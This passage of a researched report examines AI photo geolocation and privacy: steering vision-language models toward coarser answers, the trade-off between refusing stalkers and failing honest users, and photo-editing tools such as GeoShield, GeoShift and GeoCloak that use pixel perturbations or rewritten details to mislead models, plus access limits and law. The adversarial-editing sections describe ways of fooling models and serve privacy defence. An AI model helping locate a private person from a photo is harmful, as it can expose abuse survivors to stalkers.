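When the method makes an answer vaguer, $\mathbf{v}$ is the average difference between the model's states when it gives very coarse answers and its states when it names a city or country. When the method makes an answer more exact, $\mathbf{v}$ is the average difference between the model's states when it gives exact answers and its states when it names a city or country. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method shifts the model's states. If the chosen level is the middle one, the method makes no change.

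| Model | Matched the judges | Too exact | Too vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9% → 54.1% | 23.0% → 16.9% | 37.0% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.3% → 58.5% | 43.6% → 30.7% | 9.1% → 10.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 38.7% → 54.3% | 40.7% → 28.0% | 20.6% → 17.7% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 33.0% → 54.1% | 26.2% → 18.8% | 40.8% → 27.1% |

Three of the four steered models became less likely both to reveal too much and to reveal too little, which the written policy never achieved. Scores on general abilities fell by less than three percentage points in 11 of 12 checks. But 41% to 46% of replies still gave the wrong level of detail. When the judges wanted a photo's location withheld, the steered models still revealed too much 33% to 54% of the time.

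Choosing the wrong level explains only part of this. Even when Chen and colleagues supplied the judges' level for each photo, the answers matched it only 65% to 74% of the time, because steering doesn't always produce the intended kind of answer. Ordinary fine-tuning beat steering on two of the four models and reached 64% on Qwen3.5, though it badly damaged InstructBLIP's ability to answer other questions about pictures.

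The results on DoxBench are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues decided that a model should withhold the location of private homes, name the city for people in public, and give the exact place for harmless pictures. Steering improved all four models, but they still chose the right level of detail for only 30% to 44% of the photos. Homes made up 65 of the 101 test photos, so a model that refused everything would have scored 64%. Such a model would be useless to anyone with a harmless picture, but it would have been better for a woman worried about a photo of her house.

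All four models are small, with 3 billion to 11 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of steering on a leading commercial model. Larger models might be easier to steer because they interpret images more accurately. They also recognize more places, so each failure could reveal more.

### The same photo from two people

Even if these methods worked perfectly, and every model always gave the answer the judges wanted, models still couldn't help the woman mentioned earlier without also helping the violent husband she left. She wants to know whether the view from her new kitchen gives away her street. He can find the picture on her sister's account, upload the same file and ask the same question.

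A rule based only on the image must treat these two people the same, and the two most natural additional checks don't help much. The model could ask why the user wants to know, but the husband can say that it's his own kitchen. It could also consider the rest of the conversation, as OpenAI's new guidance on context suggests. That may well expose a man who has spent a week complaining about the wife who left him, but not a more careful man who hasn't mentioned her. It could also make the honest user look suspicious, because a frightened woman asking about her own photo may well mention her husband, her old address and her fear that someone could find the new one.

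Patterns across requests don't reliably identify stalkers either. Someone who uploads thirty photos of one person's life in a single evening may be a stalker, or may be a woman checking whether anything she has posted since she moved reveals where she lives.

The objection holds for any single picture, but it is less damaging to a policy that covers many pictures, because different photos attract different mixtures of people. Many tourists might ask about the Las Vegas Eiffel Tower, and hardly any of them mean harm. Fewer people have an innocent reason to ask for the address of an unknown house. A model that identifies landmarks freely and is careful with houses will often misjudge individuals, but it can still refuse a larger share of requests from stalkers than from everyone else.

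Instead of refusing or giving an exact location, a model could name only the city or a landmark. That would be enough for many honest users, including most blind users and people curious about a vacation photo, though it can still help a stranger who had no idea where to start. People who need the exact spot, such as those tracing abused children or verifying footage that a witness filmed from her home, would need some other way to get exact answers.

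The model could instead tell the woman with the kitchen photo that the tram stop and church tower in the window would probably let someone find her street, without naming the street. She could then crop the picture or take it down. The same answer would give her husband some help by showing him which details to search for, but he would still have to do the search himself. None of the three levels in VLM-GeoPrivacy fits this answer, so it would count as a refusal even though it gave her most of what she wanted.

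### A thousand requests

How serious the drawbacks of these policies are depends on how rare stalkers are among the people asking. Nobody outside the companies seems to know that, so all the figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 requests for the exact location of a photo. In one scenario, 10 come from people who mean harm, and in the other, only one does. The name of the city would satisfy 60% of the honest users, while the other 40% need the exact place. The company can refuse everyone, name only the city, or let the model decide from each image how precisely to answer. Assume that, when the model decides, it names only the city for 80% of the malicious requests and 20% of the honest ones.

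| Policy | Honest users left without what they need, per malicious request limited (10 malicious in 1,000) | The same (1 malicious in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 99 | 999 |
| Name only the city | 40 | 400 |
| Judge the image | 10 | 100 |

For the last row, with 10 malicious requests, the model limits 8 of those 10 and 198 of the 990 honest ones. Of the 198, 40% needed more than a city, which is about 79 people, or roughly 10 for each malicious request. In general, the number is

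$$\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{f}{d} \times c$$

where $p$ is the share of requests that are malicious, $d$ and $f$ are the shares of malicious and honest requests that the policy limits, and $c$ is the share of those honest users whom the limit leaves without what they need.

When stalkers are ten times rarer, every policy restricts about ten times as many honest users for each stalker it limits. Better judgment by the model can't change that, but it does reduce the number of honest users restricted per stalker at any given rarity. In this example, the policy that relies on the model's judgment restricts a quarter as many honest users per stalker as naming only the city for everyone, but it lets through two of the ten malicious requests, which a city limit for everyone would have stopped.

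The model's accuracy does not change the ratio of malicious to honest users who are denied a correct answer. If the model finds the right street only one time in five, refusing eight malicious requests prevents fewer than two correct answers on average, and only one in five of the honest users refused would have got the right street too.

Giving ten curious people only a vague answer, such as "a suburb of Sacramento", seems justified if it obstructs one stalker. It seems less justified if some of the ten are looking for a missing child, or if the true ratio is closer to a thousand to one. A company could estimate the ratio by having staff review a sample of its location requests, although the most convincing liars would still look honest.

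### When another model will answer

The example also assumes that a user who gets no answer gives up. He could instead turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Such a model may come with safeguards, but whoever runs it can change how it behaves, so steering offers no protection there. Chen and colleagues assume that users can send questions to the model but can't access its internal workings. This is true of ChatGPT but not of a downloaded model.

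Open-weight models are now good enough for this to matter. In Anthropic's test on Flickr photos, Kimi K3 came within 1 km on 16.7%, compared with 23.7% for Claude Mythos Preview and 18.0% for Claude Opus 5. Suppose that a share $s$ of the stalkers whom one model refuses turn to another that is $r$ times as accurate. The share of successful searches that the refusal prevents is then

$$1 - s r$$

If everyone switched from Mythos Preview to Kimi K3, refusals would prevent about 30% of successful attempts to locate someone. If everyone switched from Opus 5, refusals would prevent about 7%. If half of the users gave up rather than switching, those figures would rise to about 65% for Mythos Preview and 54% for Opus 5. So the effect of refusing depends more on how many people switch than on how good the alternative is.

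Nobody has measured $s$. The attacker Luo and colleagues have in mind is good with technology and would presumably switch to another tool. Many abusive partners have less technical skill. The men Freed and colleagues heard about in New York used the menus and buttons in front of them, and a chatbot's refusal might stop such a man, at least for the evening. It might also stop someone with a passing grudge, whose anger may fade before they find another tool.

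A refusal at most delays a fixated stalker, who has months to find a way around it. He also loses little by switching from a chatbot that keeps a record of his questions to a program on his own computer.

Everyone else is held back mainly by inconvenience, and that can change quickly. Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware or an account with a company that hosts it, and many people wouldn't know where to begin. If someone builds one into a free app with an upload button, the men who use only menus and buttons will be able to use it too.

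## Protection outside the model: edited photos, limited access and law

A refusal protects someone only if the person looking for her uses a model that refuses. Editing the photo can work against any model. In one test, the best editing program cut the share of photos that models placed within 1 km of where they were taken by about 85%, but someone has to run it before posting the photo. Limiting access to specialized tools has probably achieved less, because general chatbots could soon do the same job. The law mostly deals with what people do with a location, and seldom with how they got it.

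### Small changes that mislead a model

Small changes to many pixels can greatly shift the numbers that a model uses to represent a photo, while the photo looks much the same to a person. GeoShield, a program that Xinwei Liu and colleagues published in 2026, exploits this. It finds the parts of a photo that give away the location, then searches for pixel changes that weaken the geographic information in the numbers. If $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel value $i$, on a scale where 1 is full brightness, the limit is

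$$|\delta_i| \le \frac{8}{255} \quad \text{for every } i$$

or about 3% of full brightness.

Companies keep the inner workings of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini secret, so GeoShield has to calculate its changes to a photo on public models, and those changes may not mislead the closed models.

The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* has the same problem but changes the photo with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it in steps. The method adds noise to a compressed version of the photo. As the diffusion model rebuilds the picture, the method uses GeoCLIP, a public model that matches photos with coordinates, to steer it toward a false location. Three people rated the results above 4.85 out of 5 for both naturalness and similarity to the original.

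The table shows how often five models came within 1 km on DoxBench photos of homes with a recognizable person in the picture.

| Model | Original photo | After GeoShield | After the diffusion method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.1% | 10.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 14.9% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 17.1% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8% | 10.8% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 6.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

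GeoShield barely affected Claude Opus 4.5. The inventors of the rival method ran this test and may not have used GeoShield at its best, but a second group also found problems with it. In *GeoCloak*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GeoShield against 11 combinations of models and methods. It reduced the share of photos placed in the right city from 41.2% to 19.7%, and two people rated the edited pictures only 2.5 out of 5 for overall quality.

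The diffusion method hides the street much better than the city. Gemini 2.5 Pro still placed 46% of the photos within 25 km of where they were taken, down from 61%. Hiding the street may be enough for a woman whose former partner already knows her city, but it helps less if she has moved across the country and wants to keep the move secret. An optional extra step replaces revealing details in the photo to hide the region or country.

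The paper also mentions pushing predictions more than 2,500 km from the true location, but only one model's guesses moved that far on average, and only on street views. On the photos of homes, guesses moved 140 to 350 km on average.

Such changes may also stop working over time. Shi and colleagues point out that alterations tuned to mislead one model may not mislead others, and models are changing fast. A photo posted in 2026 may still be online in 2030, when anyone who saved it can try again with a better model.

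### Rewriting the details

The alternative is to change what the photo shows. Shi and colleagues found that small details such as signs tend to reveal the exact location, so they built a program called GeoShift that edits them. It chooses a distant place that looks similar and changes a few details to match it, leaving the climate, terrain and plants as they are. In one photo from San Diego, it changed the word "Berkeley" to "Sydney", renamed a ship, replaced the US flag with Australia's and added a faint watermark with a date and a place in New South Wales. The model then placed the photo in Sydney.

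Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of the 525 outdoor photos described earlier within 1 km of their true location, but only 3.8% after GeoShift edited them. Its median error rose from 9 km to 1,156 km. GPT-5-mini's share within 1 km fell from 17.0% to 2.5%. Shi and colleagues also compared GeoShift with simpler kinds of editing, using GPT-5-mini to locate the edited photos.

| Edit | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
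|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 48.4% |
| Adding only a false watermark | 15.6% | 43.6% |
| Removing the revealing details | 10.9% | 44.0% |
| Asking an image generator to imitate the false place | 9.5% | 33.9% |
| GeoShift | 2.5% | 9.1% |

Removing details did little to hide the city, presumably because the rest of the picture still matched the true location. GeoShift instead gives the model a false location that most of the picture seems to support.

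Attackers who knew about the edits and adapted to them did better, locating 9.0% of photos to within 1 km with Gemini and 5.1% with GPT-5-mini, though under more lenient scoring. In 35% of GeoShift's failures, a distinctive combination of details still identified the place. In the other 65%, the model detected that the edited details clashed with the rest of the scene and disregarded them. Better models will probably detect more of these clashes, although better editing programs should also leave fewer.

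GeoCloak, the program that Wu and colleagues built, combines rewriting with pixel changes. One AI agent lists the clues in a photo and guesses where it was taken, and another edits the photo. They normally repeat this until the first agent names the wrong country or they have done 20 rounds. The editing agent starts with the clue

$$c^* = \arg\max_i \frac{s_i}{|r_i|}$$

where $s_i$ scores how precisely clue $i$ identifies the place and $|r_i|$ is the area it covers in the picture. A small street sign therefore comes before a large building that gives away equally much. If an edit changes the main objects or makes the photo look too different from the original, the program undoes it.

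In one photo from Rabat, Morocco, GeoCloak replaced a Moroccan license plate with a French one, and the first agent's guess moved to Casablanca. Two attempts to change a shop sign altered the photo too much. GeoCloak then replaced a Moroccan sofa with a European one, and the guess moved to Oran, Algeria.

Against the same 11 combinations as before, GeoCloak cut the share of photos placed in the right city from 41.2% to 9.9%, and its pictures scored 4.4 out of 5 for quality. Most of the protection came from rewriting. On one of the four photo collections, pixel changes alone cut the share from 24.1% to 15.4%, rewriting alone cut it to 5.1%, and the two together cut it to 4.0%.

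An edited photo can lead a model to guess the wrong country but still land close to the true location. GeoCloak replaced an American highway sign with a Canadian one, which moved the guess from Southfield, Michigan, to Windsor, Ontario, only about 25 km away. The program counts that as a success, but the new guess wouldn't mislead a man who knows that his former wife lives near Detroit.

GeoShift costs about 6 cents and takes 36 seconds per photo, while GeoCloak typically costs 32 cents and takes about eight minutes. Both also require the photo's true location. If they run on a commercial AI service, a woman in hiding has to send a company both the photo and the location she is trying to conceal. She could avoid this by running open models on her own computer, if she has the hardware and skill. However, open models protect photos somewhat less well. A fully open version of GeoCloak left 7.4%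 of cities identifiable, compared with 4.0% for the main version.

### Blurring and noise

Anyone can blur part of a photo, but Luo and colleagues concluded that this gives only limited protection, though their figures are better than that suggests. When they blurred clues by hand in what appear to be about 20 photos, the average share that three models placed within 564 m of the true location fell from 37% to 11%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro still placed a quarter of the blurred photos that precisely, and its median error rose only from 1.0 km to 1.6 km.

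These results probably overstate how well blurring works, because the researchers knew which clues to look for. Someone who blurs her house number may miss less obvious clues, such as the trash can.

Random noise, the kind of grain seen in a bad night photo, worked less reliably. Luo and colleagues added it to 50 photos at each of their three risk levels and gave the noisy photos to o3. Moderate noise protected photos of homes fairly well but barely increased o3's errors on photos of people in public. In one picture, it made o3 misread the street names Edgewood and Norwood as Englewood and Dogwood, which made its guesses less accurate. With more noise, o3 relied on other clues instead of the signs, and its accuracy partly recovered. Landmarks remained recognizable even at the highest noise level.

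They also tried noise designed to make models refuse. With it, no model placed any of the five test photos within 564 m, but o3 and Gemini could no longer read a road sign or count the flowerpots in the pictures. For a blind user who relies on a model to describe her friends' photos, that loss would outweigh the protection.

### What editing can't fix

None of these programs can change a picture that someone has already saved. When a woman has moved away from a violent former partner, the partner learns nothing new from old photos of the home they shared. Photos she has posted since the move are more dangerous, and she may have posted them before she knew that a model could locate them. She can take them down, but she can't know who has copies.

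She also can't edit other people's pictures. If her sister posts a photo from a visit, the sister has to run the program. Social media companies could run it when people upload photos, which *Hiding in Plain Sight* suggests, but only with the uploader's consent. Editing every photo by default would falsify millions of pictures whose owners wanted to show where they were.

The remaining risk still adds up over a whole account. At 3.8% per photo, Gemini's chance of placing at least one of 30 independent photos within 1 km is

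$$1 - (1 - 0.038)^{30} \approx 69\%$$

Separately edited photos of the same street may also point to different false cities, a sign that someone altered them. Shi and colleagues suggest editing all photos of a place to fit the same false location.

The programs have also been tested mainly against models working without human help. A person who already suspects a particular suburb can compare the houses in a photo with street-level images, even if the program has changed a shop sign. Editing therefore probably protects people better against strangers than against former partners with a good idea of where to look.

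Rewriting also falsifies a photo. A fake flag in a vacation photo does little harm, but a similar edit to a photo of a protest could make the protest seem to have happened somewhere else. Wu and colleagues accept that people could misuse GeoCloak to deceive, but argue that its subtle edits make it less suitable for this than general image generators. That isn't very reassuring, because a subtle change to a sign might mislead an investigator checking where a picture was taken.

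The false location is also a real place, so a program that pointed to a particular street could send a stalker to a stranger's home. A distant city or a large public park would be safer.

Shi and colleagues mention a simpler tool that would only warn people when a photo is risky and let them decide whether to post it. This would protect fewer photos, because people would ignore some of the warnings. But it would leave the photos unaltered, and it could run on a phone without sending them to anyone.

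### GeoSpy and restricted access

Graylark closed GeoSpy to the public after 404 Media's questions in January 2025. Three months later, OpenAI released o3, so someone who had wanted to use GeoSpy to find a woman could now try ChatGPT instead. The closure may well have stopped some people during those months, but a company can only prevent misuse this way while its tool is much better than the public ones.

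Graylark's shift to police and government customers keeps its powerful search tool away from most stalkers. The objection is that the shift leaves the tool with already powerful institutions and takes it from journalists and human rights groups who investigate them.

Allowing only police to use these tools doesn't exclude all stalkers. In *Across US, police officers abuse confidential databases* (2016), the Associated Press counted more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which officers lost their jobs, resigned or were suspended for misusing databases. Some had looked up romantic partners. If access depends only on where someone works, an officer searching for his former wife would still have it.

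A better system would also require users to state the purpose of each search. Police might have to enter a case number, and someone outside the department could review a sample of the searches. Newsrooms and child-protection groups could get access on the same terms. This would restore some of the oversight that investigators get from working with other people. But it would depend on how well the reviewers did their job, and a government could still refuse access to reporters it dislikes.

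### What the law covers

Suppose a man uses a chatbot to find out where his former girlfriend took a photo, posts the address online and then waits outside her home. The law deals fairly well with the posting and the waiting, but it is harder to apply to the search, as the table shows.

| Law | Working out the location | Publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Companies need a lawful basis, but private individuals may be exempt | Generally covered if anyone can see it |
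| California's consumer privacy law | Covers certain businesses, not private individuals | Covers certain businesses, not private individuals |
| Dutch doxing law | A crime if he means to frighten or seriously bother her | A crime if he means to frighten or seriously bother her |
| German doxing law | Not covered | A crime if the post is likely and intended to expose her to certain offenses |
| Hong Kong doxing law | Not covered | A crime without her consent, if he intends harm or is reckless about it |
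| Illinois doxing law | Not covered | She can sue if he meant to enable harm, or ignored the risk, and she suffers certain kinds of harm |
| Stalking laws | Usually only as part of repeated conduct | Usually only as part of repeated conduct |

**Working out the location.** Under the GDPR, a person's location is personal data whether it comes from metadata or from a model's guess. But the regulation exempts what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it held that posting people's details on an open website fell outside the equivalent exemption in an earlier law. Someone who works out a location in private has a stronger claim to the exemption, although stalking is hard to describe as an ordinary household activity.

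Luo and colleagues argue that models able to guess a location to within the 1,850-foot radius in California's privacy law can enable violations of that law. Such a guess doesn't break the law by itself. The law mainly gives people the right to limit how businesses use sensitive data. It also defines precise geolocation as data derived from a device, so coordinates saved by a phone clearly qualify, but a location that a model infers from a trash can in a photo may not, even if a phone took the picture. The law also excludes some information that people have made public.

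The Dutch law is unusual because it covers obtaining someone's details as well as spreading them. The maximum sentence is two years. The law could apply to a man who gets a woman's address from a chatbot and tells nobody, but prosecutors would still have to prove that he meant to frighten or seriously bother her, and he could say he only wanted to talk.

A restraining order may fit the problem better. Under California's Family Code, judges normally forbid a person under a domestic violence restraining order from taking any action to get the protected person's address or location. A man who knows he is under such an order would seem to break it just by asking a chatbot where the protected person took a photo, even if the answer is wrong. But the order protects only people who have already gone to court, and they may never find out about the request.

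Doxing laws are best suited to publishing someone's location, but they leave out people who are merely careless. The German law would probably not cover someone who names a street on a forum because he enjoys working out where a photo was taken. Hong Kong's law covers recklessness and allows sentences of up to five years if the victim or a family member suffers harm. Its privacy commissioner can also order platforms, including some run from abroad, to remove posts. Hong Kong passed the law in 2021, after doxers had targeted police officers and others during the 2019 protests. Technology companies objected that their local staff could face prosecution. A broad law can protect victims, but it can also discourage people from identifying officials who abuse their power.

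The US federal stalking offense requires at least two acts, intent to harass, intimidate or do something similar, and conduct that causes fear or serious distress or could reasonably be expected to. The law in England and Wales also requires repeated conduct, and lists monitoring someone's internet use as an example. One question to a chatbot would not be enough, but a log of 30 photos uploaded over several weeks could help show that a man's appearance at a woman's door was planned.

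### Whether the law reaches the companies

Doxing and stalking offenses depend on the offender's intent, so they rarely apply to a company that offers a general chatbot. A company that knowingly helped a man find a particular woman would face greater legal risk. GeoSpy's makers might have faced that risk if they had agreed to such requests.

US regulators have acted against companies whose products are especially useful to stalkers. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission banned the maker of SpyFone, an app for secretly monitoring someone's phone, from the surveillance business. A similar case against a chatbot company would be harder, because photo geolocation is one of a chatbot's many uses and most people who ask for it probably mean no harm.

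Data protection law offers a more direct route. According to its preamble, the GDPR applies to companies that provide the means for personal or household processing, even when the user is exempt. A company that runs a chatbot receives the photo and produces the location on its own computers. If it relies on a legitimate interest in doing this, it has to weigh that interest against the rights of the person the photo exposes. The company's case should be much stronger for a landmark than for a private home, which supports deciding image by image. But this argument wouldn't apply to the developer of an open-weight model that someone runs on his own computer, because the developer never receives the photo.

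The closest precedent concerns Clearview AI, an American company that collected photos of faces from the internet and sold face searches to police. Privacy International and others complained about it in five jurisdictions in 2021, and regulators in all five found its conduct illegal, according to Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law*. The UK regulator fined the company £7,552,800. A tribunal quashed the fine in 2023, but in October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled for the regulator. Privacy International's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* argues that the ruling stops private companies from escaping data protection law just because they work closely with foreign police.

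Privacy International took part in the case, so it has a reason to emphasize how broadly the ruling applies. Still, any foreign company that sells photo geolocation to police and handles pictures of people in Britain should worry about the ruling's reasoning. The ruling is a weaker precedent against chatbots, because Clearview built a permanent database of facial data, which the GDPR protects especially strictly, whereas a model can locate a street without keeping a file on anyone. The EU's AI Act similarly bans building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet, but has no equivalent ban on inferring where a photo was taken.

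As of 2026, no regulator seems to have penalized a company for letting a model locate people from their photos. A case would probably have to start with a complaint from someone who knew she had been located this way. It could also be slow, since more than four years passed between the complaints about Clearview and the 2025 ruling, which mainly settled whether the law applied to the company.
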